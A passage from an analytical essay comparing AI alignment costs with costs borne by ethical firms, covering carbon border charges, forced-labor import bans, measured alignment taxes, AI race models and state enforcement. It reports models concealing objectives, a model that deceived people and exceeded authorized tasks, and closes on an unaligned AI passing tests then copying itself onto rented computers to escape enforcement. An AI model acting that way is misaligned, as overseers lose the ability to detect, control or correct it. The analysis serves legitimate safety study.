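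Companies that use steel are less enthusiastic. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, reports that makers of cars and farm machinery warn that suppliers of complicated products may lack reliable emissions data. Importers would then have to use default values, which may overstate emissions. Under the deal, the charge could also be suspended for up to a year in each decade if prices rise 62 percent above their five-year average for six months.

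In October 2026, the European Parliament also voted by 474 to 82 to loosen the standard, supporting more free emission allowances for industry between 2026 and 2030, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*. If the extra allowances go to producers of goods that the border charge covers, importers of those goods should owe less too. Both groups would still bear the cost, but it would be smaller.

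### The ban on goods from Xinjiang

The United States has restricted imports made with forced labor since 1930, but for most of that time officials needed evidence about a particular producer. They could rarely get such evidence in Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other minorities and placed many in jobs through state labor programs.

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, US customs presumes that forced labor went into any goods that come wholly or partly from Xinjiang or from a company on a government list. It blocks the goods unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence to the contrary, or shows that they have no link to the region or the listed companies. The law has no minimum amount, so it covers a shirt sewn in Vietnam if any of the cotton grew in Xinjiang. By January 2025 the list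 named 144 companies. In August 2025 the government added steel, copper and lithium to its enforcement priorities, which already included cotton, tomatoes and polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels.

By early 2025, customs officers had stopped more than 10,000 shipments worth over \$3 billion, many of them from Malaysia and Vietnam. These figures don't measure how much got through. Laboratory tests provide a partial check on cotton, because its chemistry reflects where it grew and a breach of this process standard can therefore be detected in the product itself. Customs officers had 86 samples tested by May 2023, and 13 were consistent with cotton from Xinjiang. If the officers chose suspicious shipments, the share among all clothing imports would be lower. Small parcels worth up to \$800 could also enter with little inspection until the government ended that exemption in 2025.

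The ban has also led some large solar manufacturers to set up separate supply chains, which keep Xinjiang polysilicon out of panels for America but not necessarily out of panels for other countries. The EU's own ban on forced-labor goods applies from December 2027, but European authorities will have to prove that forced labor took place.

### Sales outside the strict market

A border rule protects a firm only in the market that enforces it. The table extends the steel example to sales in other markets, assuming both mills have the same emissions and no other country charges for carbon.

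| Seller and market | Carbon cost per tonne in 2026 | Carbon cost per tonne in 2034 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European mill selling in the EU | €48 | €151 |
| Foreign mill selling in the EU | €48 | €151 |
| European mill selling elsewhere | €48 | €151 |
| Foreign mill selling elsewhere | €0 | €0 |

The European mill pays for all its emissions, wherever it sells the steel, while its foreign rival pays only for what it ships to Europe. If the European mill exports a fifth of its output and has to match foreign prices abroad, the full emissions cost in 2034 would take about 4 percent of its total revenue, or roughly half its profit at an 8 percent margin. If it stopped exporting, it would have to spread its overheads over fewer sales. The border charge could thus preserve a firm's share of the European market while its share of the world market shrinks, which would count as a loss for strategy-stealing.

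The Commission has proposed compensating some of these producers. Its *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the Temporary Decarbonisation Fund* would use a quarter of the revenue from the border charge to support companies that invest in cutting emissions (European Commission, 2026). The fund would total €632 million over two years, starting in 2028 (Agence Europe, *'CBAM' compensation*). Parliament and the governments were still negotiating over it this autumn. Paying exporters may break the World Trade Organization's rules, which generally prohibit export subsidies, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth.

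Exporters would need less compensation if other countries charged for carbon too. Britain plans its own border charge from January 2027, and Silva (2026), in *UK proposes CBAM exemption for EU, EEA, Swiss steel*, reports that a draft law would exempt goods from the EU. The European charge also gives foreign governments a reason to charge for carbon themselves. If a Turkish steelworks pays €20 a tonne under Turkey's carbon market, the importer owes the EU €20 a tonne less, so Turkey can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, confirms that Turkey's scheme qualifies for this deduction.

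China's carbon market also qualifies, but only for allowances that companies buy, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026). Neder expects the deductions to be very small because Chinese companies get so many allowances free. The free allowances also let Chinese steelworks keep most of their cost advantage over European ones in markets outside Europe.

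## What alignment costs AI developers and how they act under competition

AI developers can't look up their alignment tax the way a European steelmaker can look up what it will pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Researchers have measured only parts of the tax. Their work covers lost performance and extra computing power fairly well, but delay and refused business only roughly. These measurements are still the best test so far of the hopeful argument's third premise, that the alignment tax is comparable to ethical firms' costs in size and kind.

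### Lost performance

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported some of the earliest measurements of an alignment tax in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, and the new version, InstructGPT, did worse on some tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in greatly reduced these declines.

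Recently measured losses are mostly small. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested four small language models before and after giving them further safety training. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Test | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B | Llama 3B | Qwen 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.0 | −3.7 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Common sense (WinoGrande) | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
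| Exam questions (MMLU) | −1.8 | −0.4 | −3.2 | +0.7 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | −2.3 | +2.3 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | +9.1 | +14.3 | +13.8 | +11.8 |

Excluding the truthfulness test, on which every model improved a lot, scores fell by an average of about 0.6 points. At least three of the models had already learned to follow instructions, so these figures measure the performance lost by adding extra safety rather than by aligning a model from scratch.

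A small average loss can include a large loss in one skill. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) strengthened the alignment of two models by the same amount and found little change on exam questions. But on math word problems, a Llama model's score fell from 57.0 to 54.7 percent and a Qwen model's fell from 82.2 to 65.5 percent. A developer selling the Qwen model as a math tutor would have lost about a fifth of the model's score on the skill customers were paying for.

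Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, seem especially prone to such losses. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterward restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), *Safety Tax* tried two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also caused a larger loss of ability.

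Researchers have since found ways to reduce the loss of reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning or freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) aims to avoid any loss by using moderately difficult training examples and rewards that a program can verify. According to the 2025 survey, such methods helped but still left a slight loss.

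Safety and ability can also go together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It also found that later training can make a model less safe, and so can distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. A developer that wants a cheap and safe model may therefore have to pay for safety training again.

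### Computing power, delay and refused business

The best evidence on computing power comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It uses separate programs called classifiers to check conversations for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and made Claude refuse another 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations.

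Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper design. A quick check, which reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a slower check. This reduced refusals to one in 2,000. It also cut the computing cost by a factor of 40 compared with an intermediate version, which had cost about 50 percent more than the earlier type. If the intermediate version would have added about 36 percent to running costs, the new one adds about 0.9 percent. (This is a rough figure, because the versions protected different models.)

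Safety didn't suffer in exchange, as the system resisted attacks better than the earlier ones. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found one method that got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Leike, who once feared that a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive, co-wrote the paper.

Suppose a developer spends half its revenue on running its models. A 23.7 percent surcharge on that spending would take about 12 percent of revenue, more than Anthropic's margin in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at 11 percent after adjustments. A 0.9 percent surcharge would take about 0.45 percent of revenue, almost exactly the share that the average American manufacturer spent on pollution control. But these are the costs of classifiers that stop people from misusing a model. Aligning the model itself with what its users want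 might cost more.

Delay is harder to measure. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, shelved it after safety tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That suggests a delay of about a month, though OpenAI might have released the later model in November anyway.

Even a month's delay can be expensive in an industry that grows this fast. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in three months, to \$16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about 13 percent a month. If a delay left such a company permanently one month behind, its revenue at any later date would be about 12 percent lower, and if it left the company three months behind, 31 percent lower. These are upper limits, since a company can keep selling its existing models while it tests the next one. They are still far above the cost of the classifiers, and Yudkowsky expected careful projects to take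 much more than three extra months.

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is the clearest case of a developer refusing business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court for a rehearing.

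In Carlsmith's terms this is a content cost, since Anthropic knew how to provide what the government wanted and chose not to. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the total loss, but the company's revenue still grew.

### Whether alignment pays for itself

Some alignment makes a model more valuable. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages continue that way. Training it to be helpful restricts what it writes, but customers will pay for the restricted version. In the notation of the survival condition, buyers' extra willingness to pay, $b$, exceeds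 the cost, $t$.

Other restrictions cost developers little because they rule out behavior that no customer wants to buy. A company that needs its invoices processed gains nothing from a model that makes secret long-term plans. If all of alignment were like this, competition would encourage developers to provide it even if they had no ethical motive.

Customers pay for what they can observe. They can tell when a model ignores instructions, but not when it will fail once after years of good behavior, or when it is hiding what it is trying to do. Certification reduces this problem for Fair Trade coffee, but there is no comparable way to check an AI's goals.

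Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also distinguishes harm to a company's customers from harm to other people. A company whose product injures its buyers loses sales as well as having to pay damages. Customers have less reason to leave if an accident mostly hurts other people, and the courts can't take more than the company owns.

Suppose a precaution costing \$500 million a year would remove a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a disaster that costs the public \$10 trillion. The expected harm is \$1 billion a year, so the precaution is worth buying. But a company worth \$1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only \$100 million a year. It would save money by skipping the precaution, even if courts held it fully liable. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

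Hidden failures also distort measurements of the tax. According to Nolan, the prospectus says that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A model that had only learned to hide its goals could pass every safety test with no loss of ability, and researchers would then record a tax of zero for a model that was not aligned.

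The third premise therefore holds for the costs that researchers have measured well. Screening conversations and training a model to refuse harmful requests cost about as much as ordinary compliance, and some alignment is profitable. The cost of preventing rare or hidden failures is unknown, and developers have little commercial reason to find out.

### Whether AI can make compliance cheaper

AI may also reduce the cost of following safety rules. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to test other systems, write up the results, watch for accidents and notify regulators. This would help small developers most, since large ones can already afford specialists. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest writing rules that take effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a set cost.

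Such a trigger would repeat the selection that kept many American safety rules affordable. Cheap rules would take effect while expensive ones were delayed, no matter how necessary they were. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect some costs to remain. An AI can write the report on a failed safety test in seconds, but the developer still has to fix the model and delay its release.

Automating alignment research could save more money, but misaligned models could undermine the work meant to detect their misalignment. A tannery's treatment tanks don't carry this risk, because they can break down but can't falsify the water tests. Nolan quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research".

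### Why developers may race although they expect to lose by it

Ethical firms mostly worry about losing sales to cheaper rivals. AI developers also worry about who will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down, which reduces its chance of winning.

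If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model of ordinary markets, by contrast, the number of competitors often has no effect on a firm's standard.

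An invented example shows why a firm would race for a prize with a negative value. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, and every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent with few firms and 50 percent with many.

| Expected payoff to a firm | Few firms | Many firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It wins the race | +25 | −25 |
| A rival wins the race | −45 | −75 |
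| Advantage of winning over losing | 70 | 50 |

With many firms, everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI, because each firm would then get zero. A firm that controlled the whole industry would stop. But a firm that expects its rivals to continue would get a certain −75 by dropping out, instead of a chance of −25.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses similar reasoning to reach the bleaker conclusion that making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter any firm from racing, because the winner and the losers bear the cost equally. If the catastrophe in the example cost each firm 300 instead of 150, both payoffs with many firms would fall by 75, but the advantage of winning would still be 50.

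Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues explain in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. Firms may also ask for common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep up, much as German carmakers supported strict exhaust limits. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When fewer firms compete, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can invest in both speed and safety.

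### When developers wait for one another

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can also make firms too slow to release AI systems. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release a new system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that isn't. Releasing early wins customers, but the firm has to pay for part of any harm.

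If private tests are very accurate, the two firms would earn most in total by testing first, yet each may release early for fear of losing customers to the other. If private tests are poor and the two systems are so similar that they share the same flaws, each firm has a reason to let its rival go first, so that it can watch what happens and avoid the cost of a failed release. In general, firms rush when the risk is moderate, wait too long when it is higher, and neither releases when it is very high.

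Danger deters firms in this model because a firm that releases an unsafe system pays for some of the damage, while a rival that waited doesn't. The race models instead assume that everyone suffers equally. Choi and colleagues' assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than it fits an AI that escapes human control, which no company could withdraw. Developers may therefore be reckless about the worst failures even if they are careful about ordinary ones.

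Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would both hold back their AI development without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms can advance faster. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can either race or advance only as fast as safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

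Firms that start level with safety research do better by pacing together than by racing when

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, adjusted for how it grows over time, and $g$ is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate $\beta$. Suppose profits grow 10 percent a year if both firms race, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Pacing would halve profit growth to 5 percent, so pacing is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5 percent a year.

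Even then, the firms may fail to pace their development. They race when risk is low, and only pacing is stable when risk is high. In between, either racing or pacing can last, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, so work that reduces the alignment tax may also help developers agree to bear the rest. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a six-month lead before its rival responds.

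None of these models can predict what today's developers will do. Nobody knows the critical number of firms or the yearly risk of disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, while the industry has more. But the models show which facts matter, such as who would suffer from a failure and whether rivals can see each other's progress.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic had committed to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous website hostile to the company, quotes the old wording as "will pause training until". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and turned some of its main safety objectives into public goals. The company said parts of its original theory of how the policy would bring about change hadn't worked.

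According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to help build better AI, and it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Alexander's garment maker was in much the same position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for pacing in September 2026, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. The firms are still racing while publicly supporting pacing, as one would expect if racing and pacing are both stable outcomes and no firm wants to slow down first.

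According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to act alone in one respect, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. This costs much less than a pause and could make pacing easier, since rivals would have less reason to suspect that Anthropic was hiding a lead.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm's promise to slow down influences its rivals only if they believe it. Rivals had little reason to rely on a policy that Anthropic could rewrite, so the withdrawal doesn't show that such promises can't influence them.

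Some safety policies now explicitly take rivals' behavior into account. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a clause that requires both the board and an independent trust to approve the risk report when Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' systems already pose similar risks. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

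Each clause is reasonable for a single company, because stopping may achieve little if the danger exists anyway. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. Dewatripont and Tirole predicted something similar for ethical firms with no profit to spare, although these developers are much richer than those firms.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is contrary evidence, since a leading developer accepted a delay while its rivals kept working. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble staying within the tasks they had authorized. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements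 were slowing releases.

The decision may also have been good business, because customers don't want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. The decision fits Choi and colleagues' model, in which a firm holds back a product if its tests give a clear warning and it would bear some of the losses from a failure. It provides less evidence about what OpenAI would do if the warning were ambiguous or the failure would harm people who weren't its customers.

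Anthropic's conduct was similarly mixed. In the month it gave up its commitment to pause, it also refused the military's terms and accepted the consequences. By refusing, it risked losing one group of customers, whereas by pausing it could have lost its place among the leading developers. Companies may be more willing to keep a standard when their possible losses are limited, which would be consistent with the proposal to concentrate the safety tax on a few dangerous actions.

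### Anthropic's success as evidence

Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation during its dispute with the Pentagon. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the company was worth roughly \$1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). An optimist could call this the best example yet of a scrupulous firm beating its rivals.

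Anthropic's case is weaker evidence about alignment taxes than it looks, because nobody knows how much more Anthropic spends on alignment than its rivals do. OpenAI also tests its models and delays releases, so both companies may bear much of the same cost. Few others can raise the money to compete with them, which protects the leaders somewhat as a patent protects a drug company. Customers do still switch between developers, and Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

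Critics also dispute that Anthropic has kept the standard. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to give up the pause commitments. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. If the critics are right, Anthropic resembles Etsy, which prospered after letting its B Corp certification lapse.

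Anthropic is better protected from impatient shareholders than Etsy was. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. An activist fund would struggle to force out Anthropic's leaders the way investors did at Danone. But those leaders can still relax the company's standards themselves. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and asks whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead American developers to rethink their guardrails.

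Sharma suggests that a board prepare for that test by asking, before it approves a launch, what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, its promises to customers and its managers' pay. A company is unlikely to use its power to delay a launch if doing so would cause a financial crisis.

### Why rivalry between developers is only indirect evidence

The strategy-stealing assumption is about competition between aligned and unaligned AI systems, not between the companies that make them. No developer wants an unaligned system. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much to spend on preventing one, so they compete like two tanneries that treat their wastewater to different degrees. An unaligned AI might be more like Carlsmith's locust-like agent, which would have no interest in a deal to slow down.

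A developer's market share also doesn't measure how much influence aligned AI has. The most careful company could win every customer and still deploy a model with hidden goals, in which case its commercial success would increase the influence of unaligned AI.

Competition between developers also involves different costs from competition between aligned and unaligned AI systems. Developers pay to train and test a model and to screen its conversations. An aligned system competing with an unaligned one would keep losing time or money after its release, each time it waited for a person's approval or passed up a profitable lie. Knowing that a safeguard adds 0.9 percent to the cost of an answer is therefore little help in estimating how much an AI would lose by negotiating honestly with a dishonest one.

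Rivalry between developers does affect how that contest would begin, because it influences how much alignment research companies do before they give AI systems more independence, and so how large a tax aligned systems would still face. A developer that releases a model three months early because a rival is close behind may leave the tax higher than it had to be.

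## State enforcement and other differences between firms and AI systems

The firms in the economic record all competed under governments that limited what their rivals could do. Aligned AI systems may have to compete without such limits on their rivals, or under a government that unaligned systems can evade.

A state can help a firm that pays for a costly standard in three ways:

- It can impose the same standard on the firm's rivals, which turns a unilateral cost into a common one.
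- It can enforce contracts through which private parties impose the standard, like the one between clothing brands and unions in Bangladesh.
- It can stop rivals from using theft or force.

This help affects the hopeful argument's second premise, that ethical firms survive real competition. If the law makes a firm's rivals pay the same cost, the firm's survival is weak evidence of how it would do against rivals that don't pay. The help also affects the fourth premise, that AI competition resembles market competition, because AI systems may compete where no state can help.

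### What each firm needed from the state

The table classifies the main cases by the help each one had.

| Case | Same standard for rivals | Enforceable private contract | Protection from theft and force | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New England cotton mills before 1938 | Only within each state | No | Yes | Lost most of the market |
| American factories under the 1938 labor law | Yes | No | Yes | The federal minimum age lasted |
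| American battery recyclers | Yes, but not in Mexico | No | Yes | Lost about an eighth of their output |
| European steelmakers under the carbon border charge | Yes, for sales in the EU | No | Yes | Too early to know |
| New York inspection garages | Yes, but weakly enforced | No | Yes | Some passed cars that should have failed |
| Bangladeshi factories in the Accord | Partly | Yes | Yes | Made most repairs, but slowly made the expensive ones |
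| Fair Trade coffee sellers | No | Yes, for use of the label | Yes | Kept the standard in a small niche |
| Patagonia | No | Yes, but it binds only the owners | Yes | Has kept its mission so far |
| Etsy | No | No | Yes | Grew, but let its certification lapse |

Costly standards lasted best where a law or a contract made a firm's main rivals pay too. Patagonia and the coffee sellers kept their standards without this, but they had a brand or a label that some customers would pay extra for. The battery recyclers are the strongest evidence for optimism, because they sold the same product as their Mexican rivals and kept most of their business even though those rivals escaped the rule. The second premise therefore has some support, but much less than a list of surviving ethical firms would suggest.

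Every firm in the table had protection from theft and force, so these cases can't show how an ethical firm would fare without that protection. Industries where the state is weak provide better evidence.

### Tax evasion in China

Cai and Liu (2009), in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, tested whether Chinese industrial firms avoided more tax when they faced more competition. A firm that hides profit from the tax office has more money to compete with, so a firm that pays tax honestly bears a cost that cheating rivals escape.

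Nobody can observe hidden profit directly, so the researchers estimated each firm's profit from its output and its costs for materials, wages, interest and depreciation. They then compared this estimate with the profit the firm reported. The two figures would differ even for an honest firm because they follow different accounting rules, so the researchers tested whether reported profit follows estimated profit less closely in competitive industries.

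Cai, Liu and Xiao's earlier working paper, *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, covers more than 20,000 large and medium-sized firms from 1995 to 2002 and finds that firms reported less of any added profit when they faced more competition. When a firm's estimated profit rose by 100 yuan, it reported about 29 yuan more in an average industry and about 25 yuan more in an industry where the number of firms was one standard deviation higher, a drop of 13 percent. Other measures of competition gave drops of between 7 and 18 percent.

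Competition might have widened the gap without any wrongdoing by firms, for instance by leaving them with unsold stock. Cai and colleagues found almost no correlation between competition and changes in inventories, debts or depreciation, which makes that explanation less likely. In their published article, Cai and Liu also used policy changes that firms didn't control and reached the same conclusion.

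In the model in Cai and colleagues' working paper, firms evade tax because they need the money to keep up with their rivals' investments, and they lose more market share by falling behind when competition is fierce. Unlike Shleifer's explanation, this one doesn't depend on owners' falling incomes. Each firm's evasion also adds to the pressure on the others. Consistent with the model, firms with less access to credit hid more of their profit. An alignment tax could similarly slow the growth of aligned AI while unaligned AI reinvests everything.

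Evidence on whether competition increases tax avoidance is mixed. Pittman and Podolski (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in import competition lowered firms' effective tax rates by 9 percent. But *The relation between product market competition and corporate tax avoidance*, a study of Korean companies, found less avoidance where competition was stronger, especially at companies with independent boards.

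Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance*, offer a way to reconcile such results. Competition makes managers more afraid of punishment for poor performance, which pushes them to avoid tax, but it also makes the savings worth less to shareholders. They found that tax avoidance rises with competition at first, then falls. Competition therefore doesn't always spread cheating, and good oversight may reverse the effect. None of these studies measured whether honest firms lost business to dishonest ones.

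### Illegal logging in the Amazon

In *Illegal logging as a disincentive*, Santos de Lima, Merry and colleagues estimated how much business legal producers could lose to illegal ones. Brazil lets companies log parts of its National Forests, but each company must divide its part into 30 areas, log one a year, and take at most 25.8 cubic meters of timber per hectare in a 30-year cycle. Illegal loggers can take whatever is profitable.

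The researchers simulated 30 years of logging across the Brazilian Amazon. In one scenario, all loggers followed the rules. In the other, loggers on private land and unassigned public land ignored them, while logging in the National Forests stayed legal.

| National Forests over 30 years | Everyone obeys | Illegal logging elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area logged | 5.4 million hectares | 2.2 million hectares |
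| Profit | \$2.9 billion | \$1.6 billion |
| Share of Amazon timber | 7.4% | 3% |

The legal concessions lost more than half their market share in the scenario with illegal logging, although nobody logged illegally inside them. They earned more in that scenario than in the one without illegal logging only in the last three years, perhaps because the illegal loggers had used up the timber elsewhere. Total logging profits across the Amazon were 19 percent higher with illegal logging, which suggests many people would have a reason to oppose enforcement.

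These results come from a model, and two of its assumptions bias them in opposite directions. The model omits fines and the risk of getting caught, which makes illegal logging look more attractive than it is. It also holds timber prices fixed, whereas a large supply of illegal timber would probably lower them and hurt legal loggers more. Its assumption that illegal logging is widespread is realistic, however. Santos de Lima and colleagues cite reports that found it on 78 percent of the logged area in Pará state in 2011–2012.

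Illegal rivals do less damage in some industries. The US International Trade Commission estimated that nearly 11 percent of American seafood imports in 2019, worth \$2.4 billion, came from fishing that broke conservation or labor rules. Removing these imports would raise American fishers' operating income by only \$60.8 million. Catch limits may be part of the reason, since they prevent American fishers from replacing much of the missing seafood.

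Loggers and fishers mostly compete by selling their products. Sellers of banned goods such as drugs can't ask a court to enforce a contract or the police to protect them, so some use violence to collect debts and win customers. A scrupulous seller in such a market would have to survive its rivals' attacks as well as match their prices.

### What the law does for AI developers

Courts and police protect AI developers from theft, as they do other companies, though they can do little about a hacker in a hostile country. It is less certain that the state will support agreements between developers, such as agreements to test one another's models or to pause together if a model proved dangerous. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that developers may avoid such agreements for fear of breaking antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from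 colluding. An agreement to pause could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead proposes laws and official guidance that would clearly permit cooperation on safety. Even then, an American court would struggle to enforce a contract against a developer in China.

The strongest binding rules on rivals are European. As Felstead notes, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report problems. Under the act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

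The fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue. If compliance cost 10 percent of revenue, a developer might prefer to pay the fine, as a mill that depended on child labor might have preferred to pay the 1919 tax. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which is a more serious threat.

California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. A violation of California's law can cost up to \$1 million. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on the revenue Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026.

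State laws also face opposition in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress considered and rejected. CGTN (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, still wanted to remove "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures in order to win the AI race.

Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. In August 2026 the White House was drafting a process for checking powerful models before release, but Forlini (2026) reports that companies could choose whether to take part and that the government had no plans to publish the details.

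Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A company that broke a voluntary commitment would mainly risk its reputation.

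No binding rule covers both American and Chinese developers. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Abiri points out that earlier international declarations, such as the one governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, also set out principles but bound no one to them.

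Under these rules, many developers bear at least some of the same testing and reporting costs. The rules do much less for a developer that wants to spend a tenth of its revenue on alignment, because they don't make its rivals spend the same. A law could require every model to be aligned, but nobody has a reliable way for inspectors to check.

### When unaligned AI can evade or weaken the state

So far the rivals that escape a standard have been companies. A government can fine a company, seize its property or imprison its managers, and the company can't do much to stop it. An unaligned AI system may be harder to control because it could evade the law or weaken the state that enforces it.

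An AI could evade enforcement simply by behaving well during tests. A New York garage that passes cars that should fail emissions tests leaves a record of suspicious results, but an AI that waits for a better opportunity to misbehave leaves no violations to find. If it copied itself onto computers rented under false names, the police would have no owner to arrest.

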